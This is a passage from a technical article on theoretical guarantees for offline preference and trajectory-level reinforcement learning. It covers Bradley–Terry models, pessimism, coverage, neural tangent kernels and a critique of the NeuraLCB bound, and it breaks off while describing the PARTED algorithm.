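# Tangent-kernel guarantees for offline and trajectory-level preference learning

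## Logged comparisons, coverage and tangent kernels

In offline preference learning, a program called the learner learns how to act from a fixed record of comparisons. Each entry in the record holds two items, such as two answers to the same question or two complete runs of a robot, and a label for the one that a person preferred. The learner cannot try an action to see what happens or ask about a new pair. It has to produce a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation, and theorists want to know how much worse that policy can be than a good one.

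Most large systems of this kind use neural networks, which are hard to analyse. Under suitable conditions, though, a very wide network behaves during training like a linear model on a fixed set of features. The inner product of those features is the network's tangent kernel. Statisticians have good tools for linear and kernel models, which they can use to prove results about these wide networks.

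The best-known application is to language models. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, as its example. People ranked several responses to each prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then trained the language model further to produce responses with high predicted reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes an interactive form in which the system sends the person new queries as it learns, whereas the offline form uses only the first batch of comparisons.

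### One step and many steps

The simplest model of the problem is the contextual bandit. A context arrives (say, a prompt), the learner picks one action (a response) and receives a reward, and the interaction ends. The suboptimality of a policy is the average reward of the best action minus the average reward of the action the policy picks.

An episodic Markov decision process strings H such choices together. At step h the system is in a state s, the policy picks an action a, a reward r_h(s, a) between 0 and 1 follows, and the next state s′ comes from a distribution that depends only on s and a. The sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and H is the horizon. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, use the standard pair of value functions. V_h(s) is the expected sum of rewards from step h to the end, starting in s, and Q_h(s, a) is the same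 sum when the first action is a. The Bellman equation ties them together:

Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + E[V_{h+1}(s′)]

V_h(s) = the average of Q_h(s, a) over the actions that the policy takes in s

With V_{H+1} = 0, one can solve this backwards from the last step. Suboptimality is now the value V_1 of the best policy minus that of the learned policy. When H = 1, the future term vanishes, Q_1 is just the reward, and the problem reduces to a contextual bandit. A useful check on any theorem about H steps is that it should give a sensible bandit theorem in this case.

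A language model fits either description. Zhu and colleagues treat a whole response as one action. If each token (a word or piece of a word) is treated as an action instead, H is the length of the response.

The Bellman equation needs a reward at every step, but preference data does not record one. As Ren and Xie (2026) point out in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, most offline theory assumes that these rewards are available. Many real datasets instead have only one label at the end of a sequence of decisions, such as a final score, whether a checker accepted a proof, or which of two finished runs a person preferred.

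### From labels to rewards

To get from labels to rewards one needs a model of how people choose. Nearly everyone in this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(first preferred) = s(r(first) − r(second)), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

The function s is the logistic function, so two options with equal rewards are each preferred with probability 1/2, and when the rewards differ greatly, the option with the higher reward is almost certain to be preferred. For trajectories, r is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. The usual fitting method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the reward function that makes the recorded labels most probable.

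The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the label probabilities unchanged, so the data can determine rewards only up to a constant, or up to a different constant for each prompt if both items in a pair always answer the same prompt. This doesn't affect the choice between two responses, but it does affect how uncertain we are about a single reward. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two actions whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison involves only the difference, (0, 1), so no amount of data can determine the weight on the first feature. As the regularisation shrinks to zero, the uncertainty about the first action's reward grows without limit, while the uncertainty about the difference between the two rewards stays finite. Subtracting a reference point solves this problem. *Provable Offline Preference-Based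 Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) does the same for trajectories by subtracting the average reward of a reference distribution.

A second difficulty comes from the shape of the curve. The labels tell the learner about a probability, and it has to turn that probability back into a reward difference. A small error in the probability becomes an error in the reward roughly equal to the first error divided by the slope of s. The slope is

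s(x)(1 − s(x)) = e^−x / (1 + e^−x)²

and its inverse is therefore (1 + e^−x)² / e^−x = e^x + 2 + e^−x. The link-slope penalty is the largest value that this inverse takes over the reward differences the model permits. In the theorem of Zhan and colleagues the penalty multiplies the suboptimality, so the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with its square.

| Reward difference x | Chance that the better item wins | Inverse slope | Its square |
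|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 91 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | about 22,600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 | about 485 million |

The reason is that the worse item rarely wins when the difference in reward is large. It wins about once in 149 comparisons at a difference of 5 and about once in 404 at a difference of 6, so the learner has to count these rare wins to tell 5 from 6. This distinction hardly matters for ranking a single pair, since the learner already knows which item is better. But a reward model has to add and trade off rewards across items that nobody compared directly, and it needs the sizes of the differences to do that.

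The penalty also depends indirectly on the horizon. If each step pays between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two ten-step trajectories can differ by 10, which makes the factor 22,028. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, scale rewards so that a whole trajectory earns between 0 and 1. With the plain logistic curve, the penalty is then at most 5.1 for any horizon, but no trajectory can be preferred to another more than 73% of the time, and people are often more certain than that.

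### Why rarely seen actions cause trouble

Suppose the log holds rewards instead of comparisons, which makes the arithmetic easier. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, a 2021 paper on pessimism, gives an example of what goes wrong. One action always pays 1/2. Another pays 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing, so its expected reward is only 1/4. Suppose the log contains 99 draws of the safe action and one draw of the gamble, which happened to pay 1. A learner that picks the action with the highest average reward in the log will choose the gamble, whose average there is 1.

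The problem comes from taking the maximum, even though each average is unbiased. A learner that picks the highest estimate tends to pick one with a large upward error, and large errors are most common where there are few data. Jin and colleagues describe this as a spurious correlation between the policy and the errors in the estimates, because both come from the same dataset. In their Gaussian version, if ten actions are all worth zero and the log has one noisy draw of each, the highest of the ten looks to be worth about 1.5 noise standard deviations. An online learner would discover the error by trying that action again, which an offline learner cannot do.

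Pessimism is the standard repair. From each average, subtract a penalty that is large when the count is small, and choose the action with the highest result, its lower confidence bound. For rewards between 0 and 1 Hoeffding's inequality supplies a suitable penalty: the square root of log(2A/δ)/(2N), where A is the number of actions, N is the count for this action and δ is the accepted probability of error. With two actions and δ = 0.1:

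| | Safe action | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Times in the log | 99 | 1 |
| Average reward | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Penalty | 0.14 | 1.36 |
| Lower confidence bound | 0.36 | −0.36 |

The learner now takes the safe action. More generally, suppose each action's true reward is within that action's penalty of its average. The chosen action is then worth at least its lower bound, which is its average minus its penalty. The learner picks the action with the highest lower bound, so its lower bound is at least that of the best action, which is at least the best action's true reward minus twice its penalty. The loss is therefore at most twice the best action's penalty, however badly the log covers the other actions.

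However, if the rare action really were better, with an average of 0.9, the learner would still reject it until the log contained seven draws. The guarantee is only that a pessimistic learner does about as well as any policy that the data cover. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this limitation is often acceptable because, when the logging policy resembles a good one, the rarely seen actions are mostly bad.

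The difference between the two rules persists in large datasets. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* proves that for every dataset size from 500 upwards, there is a bandit where the best action is logged at least 90% of the time, yet choosing the action with the highest average still gives an expected loss of nearly 0.3. On the same problem, the pessimistic rule's loss shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size. When the best action makes up more than half of the log, copying the most frequent action does even better, with an error that falls exponentially as the sample grows.

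Using comparisons does not solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four actions in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the number n of logged comparisons. A pessimistic policy has a loss of order 1/√n in the same case.

For H steps, Jin and colleagues apply the penalty at every stage. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, estimates each Q_h from the data, subtracts a penalty, cuts the result off at the smallest and largest values it could possibly have, and picks the best action. The suboptimality is then at most twice the sum of the penalties that the best policy meets along its own trajectory. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features φ(s, a), the penalty takes this form:

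β × √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), where Λ = λI + the sum of φφᵀ over the data

Here β is a confidence width and λ is a small regularisation constant. If every action has its own feature, the square root reduces to 1/√(N + λ), and the formula becomes the earlier count-based penalty. In general, the square root measures how much data lies in the direction of φ.

### Two measures of coverage

The size of these penalties depends on how well the log covers the target policy, the one we hope to match. Jia and colleagues set out the two usual measures of coverage. State-action coverage considers each step separately. It divides the probability that the target policy visits a state and action by the probability that the logging policy does, and takes the largest ratio. Trajectory coverage does the same for complete trajectories. For both measures, a high number means poor coverage, and a value of 1 means that the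 log matches the target exactly.

Suppose a chain has one state per step and two actions in each state, left and right. The logging policy picks between them by coin toss, and the target policy always goes left. At each step the target policy goes left with probability 1 and the logging policy does so with probability 1/2, so state-action coverage is 2 for every horizon H. The logging policy produces the all-left trajectory with probability 1/2^H, so trajectory coverage is 2^H, which is 1,024 at H = 10 and over a million at H = 20.

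In 1,024 logged runs of ten steps, we would expect one to go left at every step, but around 512 to go left at any given step. A learner with a reward for each step can piece the good policy together from parts of different runs. The step-level ratio cannot exceed the trajectory-level one, because the probability of visiting a state and action is a sum over all the trajectories that pass through it. Zhan and colleagues show that for any C ≥ 1 there is a process with state-action coverage C and trajectory coverage C^H.

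The two measures agree when there is only one step. They also agree for text if the state is everything written so far, because the last state and action together determine the whole trajectory, leaving no fragments to recombine. The small ratio in the chain depends on the state not including the path that led to it.

Both measures can be defined for one target policy or for every policy in a class. Single-policy coverage is a much weaker requirement, and pessimism makes it sufficient in ordinary offline learning, where the log includes rewards. It is less clear which ratio governs learning from trajectory labels. Zhan and colleagues proved that the step-level ratio is not enough, while Jia and colleagues proved that it is enough under different assumptions.

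### A wide network as a linear model

All of this is manageable when the reward is linear in known features. Zhu and colleagues assume such a reward, and note that in a language model the features usually come from removing the last layer of the pretrained network. A tangent kernel can handle a network in which every layer is trained.

Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with parameters θ on an input x, and let g(x) be the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters, taken at the random starting point θ₀. To first order,

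f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀)

This is linear in θ, with g(x) as the features. The tangent kernel of two inputs is the inner product of their gradients, k(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′), up to a scaling by width.

A network with one hidden layer shows why width matters. Let it have m units, with f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_j σ(w_j·x), where σ is the activation function and the weights start at random. The gradient with respect to a_j is σ(w_j·x)/√m, and the gradient with respect to w_j is a_j σ′(w_j·x) x/√m. Multiply out and sum, and the kernel is an average over the m units:

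k(x, x′) = (1/m) Σ [σ(w_j·x) σ(w_j·x′) + a_j² σ′(w_j·x) σ′(w_j·x′) x·x′]

By the law of large numbers, this average converges to a fixed value as m grows, so it no longer depends on the random initialization. Because all m units contribute to the output, each weight has to move only by an amount of order 1/√m to change the output by a fixed amount. In this setting, called the lazy regime, the gradients barely change during training and the linear approximation stays accurate.

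Zhou, Li and Gu (2020) applied these facts to online bandits in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*. They showed that for any finite set of inputs with an invertible kernel matrix, a wide enough network has parameters close to its starting point at which the linearised network equals the true reward on all of those inputs. They could therefore claim to assume nothing about the reward except that it is bounded. Their algorithm adds a bonus of the form β√(gᵀ Λ⁻¹ g / m) to each estimate to encourage exploration. Offline methods subtract this term as a penalty instead. Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) were the first to do this, in the bandit setting, in *Offline Neural Contextual Bandits*.

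The lazy regime is an idealisation, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledged. They also described a version of their algorithm that trains only the linearised network and has a comparable guarantee. They expected the full network to do better in practice, because the tangent kernel does not seem to capture everything a network can represent.

One more quantity is necessary. Bounds for linear models grow with the number of features, and here that is the number of parameters, which is far larger than the dataset. A bound in those terms would be empty. Zhou and colleagues replace it with the effective dimension. For a kernel matrix K on N inputs,

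effective dimension = log det(I + K/λ) / log(1 + N/λ)

The log-determinant is the sum of log(1 + eigenvalue/λ) over the eigenvalues of K, so tiny eigenvalues add almost nothing. For example, five nearly identical inputs might have a kernel value of 1 for each input with itself and 0.99 for every pair. The eigenvalues are then 4.96 (once) and 0.01 (four times). With λ = 1, the numerator of the effective dimension is log 5.96 + 4 log 1.01 = 1.785 + 0.040 = 1.825, and the denominator is log 6 = 1.792. The effective dimension is therefore 1.02, even if the network has millions of parameters, because the data lie almost entirely along one direction.

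If the five inputs were unrelated instead (kernel value 0 for every pair), all five eigenvalues would be 1 and the result would be 5 log 2 / log 6, or 1.93. This is well below 5 because each direction appears only once in the data. With a thousand near-copies of each input, the result would rise to about 4.1, so it only roughly measures the "number of directions".

A low effective dimension does not ensure a good guarantee, because the bound of Zhou and colleagues also contains hᵀK⁻¹h, where h lists the true rewards at the inputs. For the same five inputs, this term is 0.25 if all the rewards are 1/2. It is about 80 if one input has reward 1 and its four near-twins have reward 0, because that reward pattern lies almost wholly along eigenvectors with tiny eigenvalues. The boundedness assumption permits any reward in the allowed range, but the guarantee is therefore only good for rewards that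 vary smoothly with respect to the kernel. The required width also grows as the fourth power of the ratio of the number of inputs to the smallest eigenvalue, which is about 6 × 10^10 for these five inputs before constants and depth are included. The proof needs this width, but a real network may well stay in the lazy regime at a much smaller one.

At the other extreme, the effective dimension can be too large for the online bound to be informative. Suppose there are 500 rounds with two actions each, and all 1,000 gradient vectors are at right angles to each other. With λ = 1, the effective dimension is about 100. The leading term of the bound, effective dimension times the square root of the number of rounds, is then more than 2,200, although the total loss cannot exceed 500.

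## 2021: a pessimistic bound for neural bandits on fixed data

By 2021, theorists had proved a regret bound for wide networks with online exploration and a pessimistic bound for linear models trained on logged data. A few results also applied to networks trained on logged data, but Nguyen-Tang and colleagues point out that these assumed the data covered every action well and that an oracle could find the best-fitting network.

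The online bound is for NeuralUCB, the bonus-based algorithm of Zhou and colleagues. Its regret, the total reward it loses over T rounds, is at most of order d̃√T, where d̃ is the effective dimension. The bound requires the term hᵀK⁻¹h from the previous section to be no larger than d̃.

The linear bound belongs to pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), the backward algorithm of Jin and colleagues. Let ι_h(s, a) be the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, on average, minus the estimate of Q_h(s, a). If the learned policy always picks the action with the highest estimate, then

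suboptimality ≤ (expected sum of ι_h along the best policy's trajectory) − (expected sum of ι_h along the learned policy's trajectory)

The second sum contains the spurious correlation described in the previous section. A large enough penalty makes every ι_h zero or positive, so subtracting this sum cannot increase the suboptimality, and the first sum gives the earlier bound of twice the penalties along the best policy's trajectory. With d known features, Jin and colleagues use a confidence width β of order dH, up to logarithms. If the data along the best policy's feature directions grow in proportion to the number n of logged trajectories, the suboptimality is at most of order d^{3/2}H²/√n. The logging policy may change between trajectories, even in response to earlier results.

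This bound is useless for a neural network if d counts the network's parameters. One of the networks in the experiments below has 7,840 inputs and 100 hidden units, or about 784,000 parameters. With 15,000 examples and H = 1, d^{3/2}/√n is about 5.7 million, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues therefore developed NeuraLCB, an algorithm that combines PEVI's penalty with NeuralUCB's effective dimension.

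### One pass through the log

Each of the n logged examples contains a context, the action a_t that the logging policy took, and a numerical reward r_t. (Analyses of neural networks trained on comparisons came later, from 2024.) A context consists of K input vectors, one for each available action. NeuraLCB starts with random weights θ₀ and the matrix Λ₀ = λI, and goes through the log once. At example t it does three things:

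1. It defines a policy π_t that picks the action with the highest lower confidence score, f(x; θ_{t−1}) − β_{t−1}√(gᵀΛ_{t−1}⁻¹g/m), where g is the gradient at x under the current weights and m is the width.
2. It adds ggᵀ/m to Λ, using the gradient at the logged action's input.
3. It takes one gradient step on the loss ½(f − r_t)² + (mλ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², which pulls the prediction towards the logged reward and the weights back towards their starting point.

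The algorithm produces n policies and returns one of them at random. The proof relies on the fact that policy π_t depends only on the first t − 1 examples. With a single pass, the computation grows in proportion to n, whereas NeuralUCB's grows as n² because it trains a new network at every round.

### The theorem and its assumptions

With probability at least 1 − δ, according to the theorem, the expected suboptimality is at most

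κ√((d̃ log(1 + nK/λ) + 2)/n) + κ/√n + 2/n + √(2 log((10n + 4)/δ)/n)

or, up to logarithms, κ√(d̃/n). The coefficient κ measures coverage. For example, take n = 10,000, K = 30, d̃ = 5, λ = 1 and δ = 0.1. If κ = 2, the bound is 0.23. If κ = 10, it is 0.96, which is almost no information about a loss between 0 and 1.

The true reward function h can be any function with values between 0 and 1, and the noise must have light tails. The other assumptions are more restrictive:

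- **Coverage.** In every logged context, the logging policy must give the best action a probability of at least 1/κ. It need not cover any other action. This probability may depend on all the earlier data, so the log can come from a system that was learning at the time. But that system has to randomise. A rule such as NeuralUCB, which picks one action with certainty, makes κ infinite as soon as it picks a wrong one.
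- **Contexts.** Each context must be independent of the earlier data.
- **Inputs.** Every input vector has length 1, and its second half repeats its first half. Any unit vector x can be put in this form as (x, x)/√2. Together with a mirrored choice of starting weights, the repetition makes the network's output exactly zero before training.
- **Kernel matrix.** The tangent-kernel matrix on all nK inputs must be non-singular, with smallest eigenvalue at least λ₀ > 0. It is enough that no two inputs are parallel, but a log with the same context twice violates the condition.
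- **Width.** The width m must exceed a polynomial in n, K, the depth, 1/λ and 1/λ₀. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues do not give its degree in the theorem, but one condition in their proof amounts to m ≥ n^10, apart from constants and logarithms. For 10,000 examples, that is 10^40 units per layer.

The theorem also requires λ to be at least 1 and at least proportional to the depth, and puts an upper limit on the step sizes.

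### How the proof works

Some weights θ* close to θ₀ make the linearised network equal to the true reward on all nK inputs (see the previous section). For fixed depth, the trained weights also stay within a distance of order √(n/(mλ)) of θ₀, so the network is nearly linear in its weights throughout the region containing both. The linearisation error, summed over the log, is of order n^{5/3}/m^{1/6}. Keeping it below a constant requires a width m of order n^10.

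Suppose now that θ* lies inside the confidence region around the current weights. Apart from the linearisation error, every action's true reward then lies between its lower score L and an upper score U, which adds the penalty instead of subtracting it. If a* is the best action and â the one that the policy picks, the earlier argument for pessimism gives

h(a*) − h(â) ≤ U(a*) − L(â) = [U(a*) − L(a*)] + [L(a*) − L(â)]

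The last bracket is at most zero because â has the highest lower score. The other bracket is twice the penalty of a*.

The penalty depends on the feature norm √(gᵀΛ⁻¹g/m) at the best action a*, but the log usually contains other actions as well. Coverage means that the logging policy takes a* with probability at least 1/κ, so the norm at a* is at most κ times the average norm over the actions that policy might take. The remaining step is to show that the norms at the logged actions are small on average.

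They are, because each example adds information in its own direction. By a standard identity for determinants, adding ggᵀ/m to Λ multiplies its determinant by 1 plus the squared feature norm. The logarithm of the determinant therefore grows by log(1 + squared norm) at each step. For x between 0 and 1, x is at most 2 log(1 + x), so

sum of squared norms ≤ 2 log(det Λ_n / det Λ₀)

With a single feature that always equals 1 and λ = 1, the squared norms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. After 10,000 examples they add up to 9.8, while the right-hand side is 18.4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the norms is at most √n times the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives a bound of 313 here, or 429 if 18.4 replaces the sum of squares. The true sum is 199, or about 0.02 per example.

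The same determinant removes the parameter count from the bound. Λ has one row per parameter, but det(I + GGᵀ/λ) equals det(I + GᵀG/λ), and GᵀG has one row per input. In a wide network, GᵀG is close to the tangent-kernel matrix, so the logarithm of the determinant is at most d̃ log(1 + nK/λ) + 1.

The argument so far covers only the contexts in the log. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues extend it to new contexts with online-to-batch conversion, a technique from a 2004 paper by Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile. Since π_t does not depend on example t, its loss on that context is an unbiased estimate of its loss on a fresh one. With probability 1 − δ, the mean estimation error over the log is at most √(2 log(1/δ)/n), or about 0.02 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.1. A policy drawn at random from the sequence has an expected loss equal to the sequence's average. The usual alternative, a bound that holds for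 every policy the network could represent, would be vacuous for a network this large. However, the average includes early policies trained on almost no data, and the theorem does not cover the final policy on its own.

In NeuralUCB's proof, one factor of √d̃ comes from the same determinant argument and a second comes from the confidence width. Zhou and colleagues need a width of that order because noise in the rewards can push the fitted weights away from θ* in every direction the data occupy. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues use the cruder argument that θ* and the trained weights are both close to θ₀, and so close to each other, whatever the noise. Their bound on that distance doesn't depend on the effective dimension, so their final bound has only one factor of √d̃.

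### A missing factor in the confidence width

The saving depends on a step that does not seem to be valid. The calculation that follows is this reference's own.

The theorem sets the confidence width to

β_t = √(λ + C²tL) × (√(t/λ) + √(nK/λ₀)) / √m

where C is a constant and L is now the depth. It contains 1/√m because it measures a distance between weights, and weights in a wide network move very little. To turn a distance between weights into a difference in predicted reward, one multiplies by the full gradient, whose length is of order √m. The two factors then cancel. But NeuraLCB multiplies β_t by the gradient divided by √m, so the penalty is too small by a factor of √m. NeuralUCB does not have this problem. Zhou and colleagues use γ/√m as the distance between weights and γ as the multiplier of the scaled gradient, so γ does not vanish as the network widens.

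With n = 10,000, K = 30, and λ, λ₀, the depth and the constant all set to 1, the width is about 65,000 without the 1/√m factor. At m = 10^40, the printed formula gives 6 × 10^−16, so the penalty practically disappears.

A simple case shows that the theorem cannot hold as printed. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and the logging policy chose between them by coin toss. Then κ = 2, whichever action is better. The theorem limits the step sizes only from above, so they can be small enough to leave the network practically untrained, and the resulting policy ignores the rewards. The policy therefore stays the same if the two actions swap rewards. Its expected losses in the two cases add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more, however long the log is. But the printed bound goes to zero in both cases if the effective dimension grows slowly enough.

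Restoring the factor √m makes the bound valid but too loose to be useful. The width is then of order n, and the bound on the suboptimality grows as √n. Even in a direction that all 10,000 examples share, where the feature norm is about 0.01, the penalty would be about 650, although rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The proof can probably be repaired with NeuralUCB's width. The bound would then be of order κ√d̃(√d̃ + S)/√n, where S is at least √(2hᵀK⁻¹h), which brings back the second square root. The learner would also have to train the network close to its minimum on all earlier examples at every step, so it would lose the single pass that takes little compute. The proof also needs a change where it replaces the average feature norm with the norm at the logged action. That step allows an error of order κβ in every round, which is harmless only if β vanishes. Applying a concentration inequality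 to the whole sum, as the online-to-batch step does, would make the error shrink as 1/√n.

The flaw also leaves pessimism with almost no advantage over greedy selection in the proof. In a sound version, pessimism makes the bracket L(a*) − L(â) at most zero, leaving only the uncertainty about the best action. A greedy learner picks the action with the highest prediction, and its loss is at most the penalty of a* plus the penalty of â. The coverage assumption doesn't limit the penalty of â, which could be an action that the log hardly contains, so a greedy learner would need a log that covers all actions. With the printed width, however, both penalties are close to zero, so the two policies are nearly identical and the proof would give them nearly the same guarantee.

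### The experiments

Nguyen-Tang and colleagues compared NeuraLCB with five other methods:

| Method | Reward model | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| NeuraLCB | Trained network | Yes |
| NeuralGreedy | Trained network | No |
| NeuralLinLCB | Linear in the network's initial gradients | Yes |
| NeuralLinGreedy | Linear in the network's initial gradients | No |
| LinLCB | Linear in the inputs | Yes |
| KernLCB | Radial basis function kernel | Yes |

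The synthetic tasks had 20-dimensional contexts, 30 actions and up to 10,000 logged examples. The reward was a quadratic function of the input in two tasks and a cosine function in the third. The other four tasks came from real datasets, with up to 15,000 examples. In Mushroom, the learner decides whether to eat a mushroom. Eating an edible one gives a reward of 5, eating a poisonous one gives 5 or −35 with equal probability, and leaving it gives 0. Statlog (space shuttle data), Adult (census records) and MNIST (handwritten digits) are classification problems in which the right label gives a reward of 1 and any other label gives 0.

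NeuraLCB did best overall. The methods with linear models failed on almost every task, although LinLCB was competitive on Mushroom and KernLCB on Adult. NeuralGreedy trains its network the same way as NeuraLCB but without pessimism, so comparing the two isolates the effect of pessimism. NeuraLCB beat NeuralGreedy by a large margin on the four real datasets. On the synthetic tasks, NeuralGreedy also did far better than the linear models, and it nearly matched NeuraLCB on one of the quadratic rewards.

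These logs were easy in that the logging policy took the best action 90% of the time and otherwise explored, so κ was at most 1.11. A classifier that copies the logged action would be a natural baseline for logs this good, but the five baselines didn't include one. A further test on Statlog and MNIST used a harder log, in which the best policy chose only 10% of the actions and an online linear learner chose the rest. NeuralGreedy did clearly worse on this log, especially on MNIST, while NeuraLCB still performed well.

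The experiments provide little evidence about the theorem, since the networks were 20 or 100 units wide. The penalty multiplier was a constant chosen by grid search from six values between 0.01 and 10, whereas the printed formula would have given almost zero. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues also evaluated the latest policy instead of one picked at random. The Mushroom dataset has 8,124 mushrooms, so a log of 15,000 examples would have to repeat some of them, which makes the kernel matrix singular.

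NeuralLinLCB is the closest of the six to the theory, because it is the linearised network that a very wide network is supposed to resemble. It barely worked on any dataset. This suggests that the trained networks succeeded because they learned features, which the lazy regime rules out. Zhou and colleagues had found the same pattern online, where NeuralUCB beat its linearised version. But NeuralLinLCB's poor results may also be partly due to a computational shortcut.

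Λ has one row and one column per parameter, which makes it too large to invert, so Nguyen-Tang and colleagues kept only its diagonal, as Zhou and colleagues had done. This shortcut can hide the gaps in the data that the penalty is meant to detect. Suppose a model has two features, λ = 1, and all 99 logged examples have the feature vector (1, 1). The log then contains no information about the direction (1, −1), and the full matrix gives that direction a norm of 1.41, against 0.10 for (1, 1). The diagonal matrix gives both directions a norm of 0.14. In NeuraLCB the shortcut distorts only the penalty, but NeuralLinLCB also uses the diagonal matrix to fit its weights, so its predictions may have suffered too.

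Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Neural Contextual Bandits Through Perturbed Rewards*, note that the diagonal version has no theoretical guarantee. Their online algorithm does not use the matrix. It adds fresh random noise to the past rewards before each round of training and then picks the action with the highest prediction, so exploration comes from the noise. In 2023, a similar use of noise replaced the explicit penalty in offline learning.

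## 2022: neural value functions learned from one score per trajectory

NeuraLCB makes one decision per episode. When an episode has several steps, a learner can work backwards from the last one. Its target at step h is then the reward plus V̂_{h+1}(s′), the value of the next state, which it has estimated from the same log. The usual error bounds don't apply to this target because they hold for a function chosen before seeing the data.

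Suppose the log contains 100 next states, picked at random from a million. If we choose a function with values between 0 and 1 before seeing the log, its average over the log is within 0.12 of its true average with 90% probability, by Hoeffding's inequality. If we choose the function after seeing the log, we can make it 1 on the states that appear there and 0 on all others. Its average over the log is then 1, but its true average is at most 0.0001.

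An estimated value function cannot adapt to the data this freely, because it has a particular form. The standard solution is to bound the error for every function of that form at once. The covering number 𝒩 is the number of functions needed so that every function in the class is within ε of one of them. For n samples and values between 0 and H, the error is then at most

H√(log(2𝒩/δ)/(2n)) + 2ε

Because of the logarithm, the first term grows slowly with the number of functions. With H = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, it is 0.012 for a single function and 0.108 for a class that needs 10^100 functions.

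*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) calculates the covering number 𝒩 for value functions with d features and an exploration bonus, of the form w·φ + √(φᵀAφ). The vector w has d entries and the matrix A has d², so log 𝒩 is of order d² up to logarithms, mostly because of the bonus. Subtracting a penalty instead has the same effect. Jin and colleagues therefore use a confidence width of order dH, whereas a fixed target would need only √d·H. They also proved that no offline method can improve on theirs for linear problems by more than factors of d and H, so their lower bound does not rule out removing the extra factor of √d. *VIPeR* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2023) later removed the covering number by using separate trajectories for each step.

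### Tangent kernels in online value iteration

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, brought tangent kernels into value iteration for a learner that explores online. Before each episode, their algorithm makes a backward pass like PEVI's, but with a bonus in place of the penalty. It fits a kernel model or a wide two-layer network to the rewards plus estimated next-state values from earlier episodes. After T episodes the regret is at most of order

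H² √(D(D + log 𝒩)) √T

Here D is half the largest log-determinant that T inputs can produce, the paper's version of the effective dimension. Networks add an error that shrinks with the width m as m^(−1/12). When H = 1, the target contains no estimated function, so log 𝒩 disappears and the regret is of order D√T, as for kernel bandits.

The covering number depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues shrink. Yang and colleagues give a bound for three cases, each with an activation function that produces such a tangent kernel:

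| Eigenvalues | Activation | Regret, apart from some logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Zero after the first γ | Quadratic | H²√(γ³T) |
| Shrink exponentially in j^γ | Sine | H²√((log T)^(3/γ) T) |
| Shrink as j^−γ | Polynomials of ReLU | H² T^(1/2 + κ + ξ) |

In the first row, D contributes a factor of γ under the square root and log 𝒩 contributes γ². The bandit bound would be γ√T, so having several steps multiplies the bound by √γ. In the last row, κ and ξ are positive and shrink as γ grows. If κ + ξ is 1/2 or more, the bound grows at least linearly in T, and a learner could have linear regret without learning anything.

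The logarithms in the middle row can be enormous, even though the row looks almost as good as the first. For the squared exponential kernel on d-dimensional inputs, the regret bound contains (log T)^(1+1.5d). With d = 10 and a million episodes, this factor is about 2 × 10^18, although no learner can lose more than H per episode, or 10^6 H in total.

Episodes with several steps also require a stronger assumption about the problem. In a bandit, only the reward has to be smooth, as measured by the kernel. Yang and colleagues assume that for any bounded function of the next state, however irregular, the reward plus that function's expected value is a smooth function of the current state and action. They point out that assuming this only for the optimal value functions would not be enough for regret polynomial in H. The assumption can hold when transitions are random and their probabilities are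 smooth. It fails for deterministic transitions between infinitely many states, because the expected value of an irregular function is then its value at a single next state, so nothing is averaged. The network version also needs a width of order β¹²T¹³H¹⁴, where β is the bonus multiplier and exceeds H. For T = 1,000 episodes of H = 10 steps, that is more than 10^65 units.

### Splitting a score into rewards

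In Yang and colleagues' setting, the learner sees a reward after every step. In *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied a fixed log of N trajectories, each with a single score equal to the sum of its rewards, such as a car's energy use over a whole drive. The labels are still numbers rather than comparisons, but the learner now has to work out how much each step contributed.

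The algorithm, PARTED (pessimistic value iteration with reward decomposition), fits the reward and the next state's value separately. PEVI fits their sum in one regression, but that requires a reward for each step, which PARTED doesn't have.

It begins with the rewards. Let x_h be the state and action at step h. PARTED gives every step its own network f(x_h; θ_h), starts them all from the same weights θ₀, and minimises

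Σ over trajectories [f(x_1; θ_1) + … + f(x_H; θ_H) − score]² + λ Σ_h ‖θ_h − θ₀‖²

The fitted networks supply a proxy reward for each step. PARTED then runs PEVI's backward pass with a second set of networks, which predict V̂_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) from x_h. Its estimate of Q_h is the proxy reward plus this prediction minus a penalty, clipped to the range [0, H].

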